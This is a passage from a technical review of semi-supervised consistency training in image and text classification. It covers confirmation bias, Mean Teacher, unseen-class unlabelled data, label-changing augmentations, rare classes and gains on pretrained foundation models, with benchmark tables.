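Each of these remedies reinforces the model's current prediction. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a horse 0.52 for deer and 0.48 for horse. Raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1, as UDA does, makes the target for deer 0.55. If training fits this target exactly and then computes a new one, the targets in the next three rounds are 0.62, 0.78 and 0.96. UDA and FixMatch would skip this photograph at first because the model's confidence is too low. But they would use it if similar mistakes on other photographs raised that confidence.

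A network trained on its own predictions can fit the wrong ones, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. Arazo and colleagues measured its effect by training a network with its own predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labels, the validation error was 11.40 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48.54 percent on CIFAR-100. Training on blends of two images and their targets lowered these errors to 7.16 and 41.80 percent. Blending makes networks less confident, so they fit their wrong pseudo-labels less closely. But with only 500 CIFAR-10 labels, the error with blending was 32.10 percent.

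*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer. It used FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch with adaptive thresholds, but replaced weak and strong augmentation with two strengths of Gaussian noise. Adding pseudo-labels from clustering helped more early in training, when more of the model's own pseudo-labels are wrong.

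Tarvainen and Valpola describe two ways to get better targets. One is to choose the perturbation more carefully, as VAT does. The other, which they took, is to choose a better teacher. Their method, Mean Teacher, keeps a second set of weights $\theta'$ and updates it after every training step $t$:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t.$$

The teacher, the network with weights $\theta'$, supplies the targets, and training adjusts only the student's weights $\theta$. With $\alpha = 0.99$ the average covers roughly the last 100 steps, and with $\alpha = 0.999$ the last 1,000. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 at first, so that the student's poor early weights would soon have little effect on the average, and 0.999 later. Laine and Aila had earlier averaged the predictions for each image instead of the weights, but those averages change only once per pass through the data.

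The table gives test errors in percent, with the same network throughout.

| Dataset | Labels | Labels only | Π-model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | 4.35 |
| SVHN | 500 | 16.88 | 6.83 | 4.18 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 46.43 | 27.36 | 21.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 20.66 | 13.20 | 12.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | all 50,000 | 5.82 | 6.06 | 5.94 |

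Tarvainen and Valpola tested all three methods with averaged weights, so the gap between the last two columns comes from the targets used during training. This gap is largest with the fewest labels, as expected if better targets reduce confirmation bias. With all the CIFAR-10 labels, both consistency methods had slightly higher error than training without a consistency loss.

Averaging removes mistakes that come and go between training steps. If every recent version of the network has classified the horse as a deer, the teacher will probably do so too.

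### Does Mean Teacher reach a different solution?

Ghosh and Thiery argue that Mean Teacher and the Π-model with a frozen target have the same resting points, at least when the learning rate is very small. In that limit, training follows a smooth path. If the student's weights stop changing, the teacher's weights catch up with them. The teacher's targets are then the student's own predictions, exactly as in the Π-model. Their experiment on artificial data agreed with this at four averaging speeds. They suggest that the reported advantages of Mean Teacher may be statistical noise, poor comparisons or effects that the limit leaves out.

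The first explanation doesn't fit the SVHN results with 250 labels, where the gap was more than five percentage points over ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.50. The argument also shows only that the two methods share the same points where training can settle. A neural network has many such points, and early mistakes can influence which one training reaches.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that training does not converge in practice. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels for 180 passes through the data. The gradient of the consistency loss stayed large until the end, so the weights kept changing by large amounts. Between passes 170 and 180, the Π-model changed its predicted class for 7.1 percent of the test images, Mean Teacher for 6.1 percent and a supervised network for 3.9 percent. Many different classifiers are about equally consistent and accurate, and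 training keeps moving from one to another.

Averaging the weights moves the network towards the centre of this region. When Athiwaratkun and colleagues averaged two sets of weights from late in training, the error was 1.2 percentage points lower than the average error of the two networks. They then averaged many sets, without using the result as a teacher. With a large network and at least 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the Π-model did better than Mean Teacher when both used this averaging. This partly supports Ghosh and Thiery, since Mean Teacher's averaged targets gave no lasting advantage once both methods averaged their final weights. With very few labels, the targets seem to matter more.

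Averaging reduced VAT's error only from 11.26 to 10.97 percent, and Athiwaratkun and colleagues suggest that VAT may explore a less varied set of solutions. Methods that use random perturbations seem to benefit more. Do and colleagues saw a related pattern on SVHN. Adding both weight noise and a search for uncertain points helped Mean Teacher more than adding either alone, but made the Π-model less accurate and less stable, which they attribute to its lack of weight averaging.

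### Unlabelled images from other classes

Suppose a classifier is trained on a few labelled photographs of ten people and a large unlabelled collection of faces, almost all of them strangers. The classifier can only divide its probability among the ten people, so entropy minimisation, sharpening and pseudo-labels train it to be confident that a stranger is one of them.

Oliver and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labels per class. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of these were among the six. With no overlap, all the unlabelled images showed vehicles. Adding unlabelled images from mismatched classes could raise the error above that of training on the labelled images alone. The researchers did not retune the methods for this test, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

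*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) objects to experiments that keep the size of the unlabelled set fixed. In these experiments, each image from an unseen class replaces a useful one, so accuracy may fall because useful images are missing. The objection is sound, but it can't explain why a classifier would do worse than one trained without unlabelled images.

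Experiments by He and colleagues kept all the useful images and added images from unseen classes. The CIFAR-10 runs had five seen classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer), with 100 labels, and five unseen classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). The CIFAR-100 runs had 1,000 labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on the seen classes with none or all of the available unseen-class images added. The last four methods in the table are designed to cope with unseen classes.

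| Method | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100, none | CIFAR-100, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Π-model | 66.7 | 63.0 | 42.4 | 42.0 |
| VAT | 71.0 | 63.9 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| UDA | 64.5 | 55.2 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 35.4 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 29.2 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 69.2 | 24.8 | 22.2 |
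| CAFA | 65.2 | 64.0 | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.8 | 41.5 | 41.1 |

The Π-model and VAT lost much less accuracy than FixMatch. Their consistency losses only train the network to give a truck and a perturbed truck the same prediction, whatever that prediction is. FixMatch trains the network to label the distorted truck a car once it is 95 percent sure that the truck is a car. He et al. attribute FixMatch's drop in accuracy to its fixed threshold, but FreeMatch has an adaptive threshold and lost even more accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the pseudo-labels themselves seem a more likely cause.

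These runs are a poor guide to what each method can achieve. Even with no unseen classes, FixMatch did slightly worse than training on the labels alone, although Sohn and colleagues had reached an error of about 5 percent on all ten classes with 250 labels. This also weakens the finding that unseen classes can help. FixMatch's accuracy rose from 61.2 to 71.0 percent when the only unseen class was trucks, but fell to 50.4 percent when it was frogs. VAT lost accuracy with every unseen class. When the unseen images were handwritten digits, VAT's accuracy was 56 to 58 percent, lower than training on the labels alone.

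More labels probably reduce the danger from irrelevant unlabelled images. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with all 50,000 labels and extra unlabelled images from the web. The error was almost the same with 500,000 images of any kind (21.04 percent) as with 237,000 images that belonged to the 100 classes (20.98 percent).

The remedies in the table have mixed results. OpenMatch adds a detector for unseen classes to FixMatch, but lost 24 points on CIFAR-10. UASD lost nothing there, but gained almost nothing from the unlabelled images in the first place, so its robustness has little practical value. MTCF, which filters out suspected outsiders, was the most accurate method on CIFAR-10 and one of the least accurate on CIFAR-100. CAFA is perhaps the safest choice, because it stayed above the baseline on CIFAR-10 and was only one point below it on CIFAR-100.

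Newer methods are designed to learn from the outsiders. According to *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026), IOMatch puts them all in one extra class, SCOMatch selects reliable examples for such a class, and CaliMatch, from 2025, corrects overconfidence in both the classifier and the outsider detector. Researchers still usually test these methods by treating some classes of a standard dataset as outsiders, as *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) does with CIFAR and ImageNet. Real collections of web images may contain a much wider range of outsiders.

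If the classes form a hierarchy, a model can also give a less specific answer. In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) assign an image of an unknown species to the most suitable broader group. Their pseudo-labels can refer to a whole branch of the hierarchy, so an unfamiliar finch might be labelled a songbird rather than a known species. With 20 labels per class on iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, their method matched a fully supervised one.

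### Transformations that change the label

Enforcing stability makes a classifier worse when the transformation can change an image's class, because the consistency loss then trains the classifier to ignore the feature that determines the class. Rotating a 6 by 20 degrees leaves it a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. The same transformation can also be harmless on one dataset and harmful on another. Inverting the colours of a house number doesn't change its digits, but inverting the colours of a tomato can make a ripe one look unripe.

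Suppose a classifier judges tomatoes by colour alone. It gives red ones a probability $p$ of being ripe and green ones $1-p$. If every perturbed copy has the opposite colour and the loss is the squared difference between predictions, the total loss is

$$-\log p + 2\lambda\,(2p-1)^2.$$

With gradients passing through both predictions, the minimum is at $p = 0.60$ for $\lambda = 1$ and at $p = 0.51$ for $\lambda = 10$. The labels still keep each prediction on the correct side of 0.5, but barely, and no tomato would pass a confidence threshold of 0.95.

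Small perturbations of the pixels are safer here, and random noise is the safest. Noise with standard deviation 0.15 in each of 1,024 pixels shifts the average redness of an image by only about 0.005, because the changes mostly cancel out. An adversarial perturbation of the same total length could raise the redness of every pixel by 0.26, and is likely to do so because it is chosen to change the classifier's output, which depends only on colour. Miyato and colleagues note that the augmentation methods they compared with VAT rely on the strong assumption that a deformation never changes the label. VAT makes the same assumption about every perturbation within its length limit.

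The usual remedy is to choose transformations for each task. CTAugment can partly automate this choice because it tests its distortions on labelled images. It should learn to avoid strong colour changes on tomatoes if there are enough labelled tomato images to reveal the problem.

### Rare classes

A class that makes up 1 percent of the images contributes little to either the supervised loss or the consistency loss. If its images lie close to those of a common class, a boundary between the two may raise the consistency loss more than it lowers the loss on the few labelled examples. The classifier can then label the rare images as the common class and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. This can happen with random noise, adversarial perturbations or augmentation.

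Confidence thresholds can make a classifier worse on classes with few examples, because the network seldom predicts those classes with high confidence. They therefore get few pseudo-labels, and the network's confidence in them stays low. Some remedies for other failures also do harm. The penalty $R_A$, for example, usually assumes equally common classes, and Arazo and colleagues limited their study to balanced data. If two classes make up 95 and 5 percent of the images, a perfect classifier has a penalty of 0.83. It could reduce the penalty to zero only by mislabeling nearly half of the common class as the rare one.

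Rangwani addresses the problem by changing the goal of training. One measure in the thesis is worst-case recall, the share of images recognised correctly in the class where that share is lowest. A classifier that assigns every image of a rare class to other classes has a worst-case recall of zero, however high its overall accuracy. The training method adapts FixMatch to such measures. A later method uses feedback from held-out labelled images and allows the unlabelled images to have a different mix of classes from the labelled ones. But rare classes have few images to hold out. In a validation set of 400 images, a class with a 1 percent share has about four, so one mistake changes its measured recall by 25 percentage points.

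Unseen classes and rare classes often occur together, since nobody balances a collection of images before labelling it. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* reports that OpenMatch, CaliMatch and similar methods for handling unseen classes assume balanced classes and perform poorly when the unlabelled data are imbalanced. As of October 2026, these methods were therefore unreliable on the collections where they were most needed.

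## How much does consistency training add to a pretrained model?

Most of the experiments described so far trained networks from random weights, but most classifiers now start from a pretrained model, a network that has already learned general features from a large dataset. Researchers then fine-tune this model by training it further on the labelled examples for their own task. A pretrained model makes better predictions from the start, so its targets for unlabelled examples are more often right, but consistency training also has fewer mistakes left to correct.

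### Early results with ImageNet and BERT

In 2018 Oliver and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.09 percent. The best semi-supervised method in their comparison, VAT with an entropy penalty, had an error of 13.13 percent, even though it also used 41,000 unlabelled images. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so its labels were unusually relevant to CIFAR-10, but anyone could download a network pretrained on it.

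That experiment treated pretraining and consistency training as alternatives. A year later, Xie and colleagues combined them, using BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. With only 20 labelled IMDb reviews, fine-tuning BERT gave an error of 6.50 percent, and adding UDA's consistency loss lowered it to 4.20 percent. Most of the accuracy came from pretraining, but the consistency loss removed about a third of the remaining errors.

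### Do the three kinds of perturbation still differ?

*USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares 14 semi-supervised methods on 15 datasets of images, text and sound, always starting from a pretrained model. It is the only study in this section that varies the type of perturbation. The Π-model uses weak augmentation, VAT uses adversarial perturbations, and UDA and FixMatch use strong augmentation. None of the methods uses plain random noise.

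The table gives test errors in percent, averaged over all the datasets and label counts in each domain.

| Domain | Settings | Labels only | Π-model | VAT | UDA | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 37.15 | 34.72 | 34.55 | 30.05 | 30.39 |
| Text | 10 | 32.91 | 45.84 | 33.50 | 31.45 | 29.86 |
| Audio | 9 | 31.91 | 44.03 | 34.67 | 26.66 | 24.63 |

On images, strong augmentation lowered the average error by about seven points, while weak augmentation and VAT each lowered it by about two and a half. On text and audio, the Π-model and VAT had higher average errors than training on labelled data alone. Across all 28 settings, the Π-model did worse than training on labelled data alone in 18 and VAT in 8, while UDA and FixMatch each did worse in at most 3.

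The Π-model failed on text, probably because Wang and colleagues used no weak augmentation there, so two copies of a review could differ only through randomness inside the network, such as dropout. With 20 IMDb labels, its error was 49.02 percent, almost the same as guessing between the two classes. A network that gives every review the same answer would have about the same error and no consistency loss.

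VAT did best on one task, recognising short spoken commands. With 50 labels, it lowered the error from 6.80 to 2.18 percent, close to the 2.12 percent from training with all the labels. With a different pretrained audio model, VAT lowered the error from 8.95 to 2.27 percent, while UDA and FixMatch raised it to nearly 12 percent. An adversarial perturbation can therefore be the better choice for a pretrained model, although strong augmentation did better on most tasks.

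Some of the advantage of strong augmentation may have other causes. For images and text, Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate with FixMatch and used the same value for the other semi-supervised methods. UDA and FixMatch also ignore uncertain predictions, while the Π-model and VAT do not.

### Foundation models and a stronger baseline

Vision foundation models are networks pretrained on millions of images or more for use in many tasks. Two common ones are CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still benefit from unlabelled images. They chose six datasets on which a simple classifier on the frozen features does poorly, and tested each with two label counts, between 1 and 80 labels per class.

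They fine-tuned the models in several ways, including LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 12 settings. SoftMatch, like FlexMatch, is a variant of FixMatch, but it gives less weight to less confident pseudo-labels instead of discarding them.

| Model and fine-tuning | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch |
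|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all weights | 47.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 |
| DINOv2, all weights | 43.5 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

Switching to LoRA added 8 to 13 points to the labelled-only baseline, more than any consistency method did. Only CLIP with LoRA gained from unlabelled images, by 4.0 points with SoftMatch and 0.5 with FlexMatch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy pseudo-labels damage general features when training updates all the weights. This would explain why LoRA helps, but DINOv2 lost accuracy even with LoRA.

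Zhang and colleagues gave the baseline, labelled-only LoRA training, an advantage by trying 24 combinations of settings for it but only three learning rates for each consistency method. They chose among the settings without using labels, relying on measures such as how well the predictions agree with clusters in the features. On average, the chosen setting was 2.6 points less accurate than the best one, so small differences between methods mean little.

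In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) reran these methods on three random choices of labelled images and reported the setting with the highest test accuracy. The table shows some of their accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Labels per class | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images (RESISC45) | 1 | 55.71 | 62.13 | 73.17 |
| Satellite and aerial images (RESISC45) | 2 | 70.98 | 81.60 | 86.04 |
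| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 20 | 46.62 | 56.32 | 66.83 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (SUN397) | 3 | 63.35 | 63.10 | 69.68 |
| Textures (DTD) | 6 | 70.23 | 70.12 | 69.80 |
| Retinal photographs | 40 | 50.66 | 34.93 | 44.14 |
| Retinal photographs | 80 | 51.48 | 39.70 | 54.37 |
| Distances in driving scenes (KITTI) | 10 | 45.66 | 42.76 | 41.30 |

Over all 12 settings, SoftMatch was five points more accurate on average than labelled-only training, and FixMatch was slightly less accurate. SoftMatch's effect ranged from a gain of 20 points on counting objects to a loss of 6.5 points on retinal photographs with 40 labels per class. Its average gain overstates what a user could expect, because the hyperparameters were chosen by test accuracy, which nobody can do in practice.

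On more familiar photographs, FixMatch itself gives clear gains. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA on a frozen foundation model. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 and Food-101, a set of food photographs. Plain pseudo-labelling trains on the model's own predictions without strong augmentation.

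| Dataset | Labels per class | Labels only | Plain pseudo-labelling | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 64.36 | 66.35 | 77.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 80.44 | 81.64 | 84.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 84.62 | 84.84 | 86.35 |
| Food-101 | 2 | 61.64 | 58.43 | 75.13 |
| Food-101 | 4 | 73.92 | 77.78 | 85.12 |
| Food-101 | 10 | 82.29 | 84.81 | 88.91 |

On CIFAR-100, FixMatch's gain shrank from 13 points with 4 labels per class to less than 2 with 100. Plain pseudo-labelling gained only 2 points with 4 labels, so most of FixMatch's improvement there seems to come from requiring the same prediction under strong augmentation. The gains are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues reported, perhaps because a model that is right about two thirds of the time from the start supplies mostly correct pseudo-labels. The two labelled-only baselines may also have been tuned to different degrees.

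These three studies use weak and strong augmentation for their consistency methods and mainly vary how they treat pseudo-labels, so they can't show whether adversarial perturbations or random noise would do better on a foundation model.

### Pretraining can do the smoothing in advance

A pretrained model may already be stable under the augmentations that a consistency loss would use, especially if its pretraining was contrastive. Let $h(x)$ be the features of an image and $Wh(x)$ the class scores that a linear classifier computes from them. For an augmented copy $\tilde{x}$, the scores change by

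$$\|W h(\tilde{x}) - W h(x)\| \le \|W\|\,\|h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)\|,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If pretraining has reduced the change in the features to 0.02 and $\|W\|$ is 5, the scores change by at most 0.1. A consistency loss with the same augmentations then has little to correct, whatever labels the classifier learned from.

Oberman makes this argument for the augmentation graph and its penalty on differences between linked images. A unit-length eigenvector of the normalised matrix of link weights, with eigenvalue $\mu$, has a penalty of $1 - \mu$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.98 barely changes across links and has a penalty of 0.02, while one with an eigenvalue of 0 has a penalty of 1.

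With unlimited data, several kinds of self-supervised pretraining learn the functions with the largest eigenvalues. Oberman proves that training with the graph penalty leads to the same functions if augmentations never change the label. If all the pretrained features have eigenvalues of at least 0.98, any weighted sum of them has a penalty of at most 0.02 times its squared length. A linear classifier on these features is therefore smooth even when trained without the penalty. This would explain why the graph penalty did not help in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier.

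The theory also predicts that extra smoothing should help only if the features were not learned from the augmentation graph, for instance if they come from supervised pretraining or another dataset, or if the graph uses a kind of augmentation that pretraining did not. Oberman did not test this prediction.

Other studies give this theory some indirect support. DINOv2's pretraining compares differently cropped and altered views of an image, while CLIP's relies mainly on captions, so DINOv2 should gain less from consistency under augmentation. With LoRA, SoftMatch improved CLIP but not DINOv2. The theory would explain why DINOv2 gained nothing, but not why it lost almost six points. Wrong pseudo-labels are a more likely cause of the loss. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on driving scenes, SoftMatch reached 27.9 percent accuracy when it started from DINOv2 and 50.1 percent when it started from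 a DINOv2 model already fine-tuned on the labels, which was still below the fine-tuned model's own 54.0 percent.

Results on text are also mixed. On Yelp reviews with 1,000 labels, FixMatch lowered error by 5.0 points for BERT but by only 1.6 for RoBERTa, a stronger language model. With 250 labels, it made no difference for BERT and lowered RoBERTa's error by 2.7 points. Better pretraining reduced the gain with 1,000 labels, but with 250 it seems to have made the pseudo-labels good enough to use.

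### Which problems keep a clear gain?

The benefit of consistency training for a pretrained model is clearest on satellite images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on ImageNet with labels and RandAugment on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land in ten classes. With two labels per class, the error was 27.12 percent with the labels alone, 24.77 percent with VAT and 11.15 percent with UDA. A second pretrained network showed the same pattern, with errors of 44.32, 40.63 and 18.15 percent. Consistency training on satellite images therefore still helped, even though the model was already stable under RandAugment on ordinary photographs. Strong augmentation rarely changes the label of a satellite image, because a field seen from above is still a field after a rotation or a change of brightness.

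Consistency training doesn't always help much when images differ from the pretraining data. Images of kidney cells look nothing like ImageNet photographs, yet with 50 labels per class UDA lowered the error only from 54.10 to 51.42 percent. The Π-model, with weak augmentation, lowered it to 47.50 percent. In *AgentSSL*, consistency training mostly worsened results on retinal photographs. Signs of disease in these images can be small or faint, and strong augmentation may cover or distort them. In driving scenes, the label depends on distance, and cropping can change how far away things appear.

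Consistency training can also help on data similar to the pretraining data if the classes are hard to tell apart. On photographs of 200 bird species with 5,959 labels, FixMatch lowered the error from 41.55 to 31.74 percent. But even with pretraining, unlabelled images from unseen classes can reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that FixMatch's accuracy on the same bird dataset fell from 65.76 to 60.46 percent when the unlabelled images included other species.

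With only one to four labels per class, even a pretrained model may be too inaccurate to supply its own training targets. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (David and Weinshall, 2026) returns to label propagation instead. Its method, VAST, links images that have similar features in a frozen self-supervised model, spreads evidence about classes along these links to the unlabelled images, and trains a classifier on the resulting class probabilities. The pretrained features provide a meaningful distance between images, which label propagation on pixels lacked.

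With one label per class on CIFAR-100, VAST reached 39.2 percent accuracy. CoMatch and FreeMatch, which train the whole network on its own confident predictions, reached 30.7 and 9.8 percent. David and Weinshall attribute those low figures to training that failed to converge. They also found that such methods did not consistently beat training on the labels alone.

Unlabelled images can help a pretrained model without a consistency loss. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, averaged the four models' predicted classes and trained a new model on the result. Average accuracy with LoRA rose from 55.7 to 60.5 percent for CLIP and from 56.0 to 61.2 percent for DINOv2. Part of this gain comes from combining two foundation models, since predictions from DINOv2 alone raised its accuracy only to 56.7 percent. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*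 (2026) also reports average gains from pseudo-labels adjusted to match the expected share of each class. When labels were scarce, eight unlabelled images per class were enough for a noticeable improvement.

Lin and colleagues had AI agents search for suitable methods by writing semi-supervised programs for the same six datasets, and the best program beat the best existing method in 8 of 12 settings. On retinal photographs with 80 labels per class, one program reached 73.47 percent accuracy, against 54.37 percent for the best existing method, SoftMatch. The program compared each image's frozen DINOv2 features with those of labelled examples, without training a classifier, and took account of the order of the disease stages. On two wildlife detection tasks, however, agents with access to unlabelled images did no better than agents without it.

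All these gains depend on choosing the right method, which is difficult with few labels. When Lin and colleagues chose among the existing methods and settings without using labels, accuracy fell short of the best choice by between 1.7 points on scenes and 42.7 points on retinal photographs. Comparing the candidates on at most 25 labels gave much smaller losses on average. At 50 percent accuracy, an estimate from 25 labels has a standard error of 10 points, which is small enough to detect a method that has failed badly but too large to confirm a gain of two or three points.
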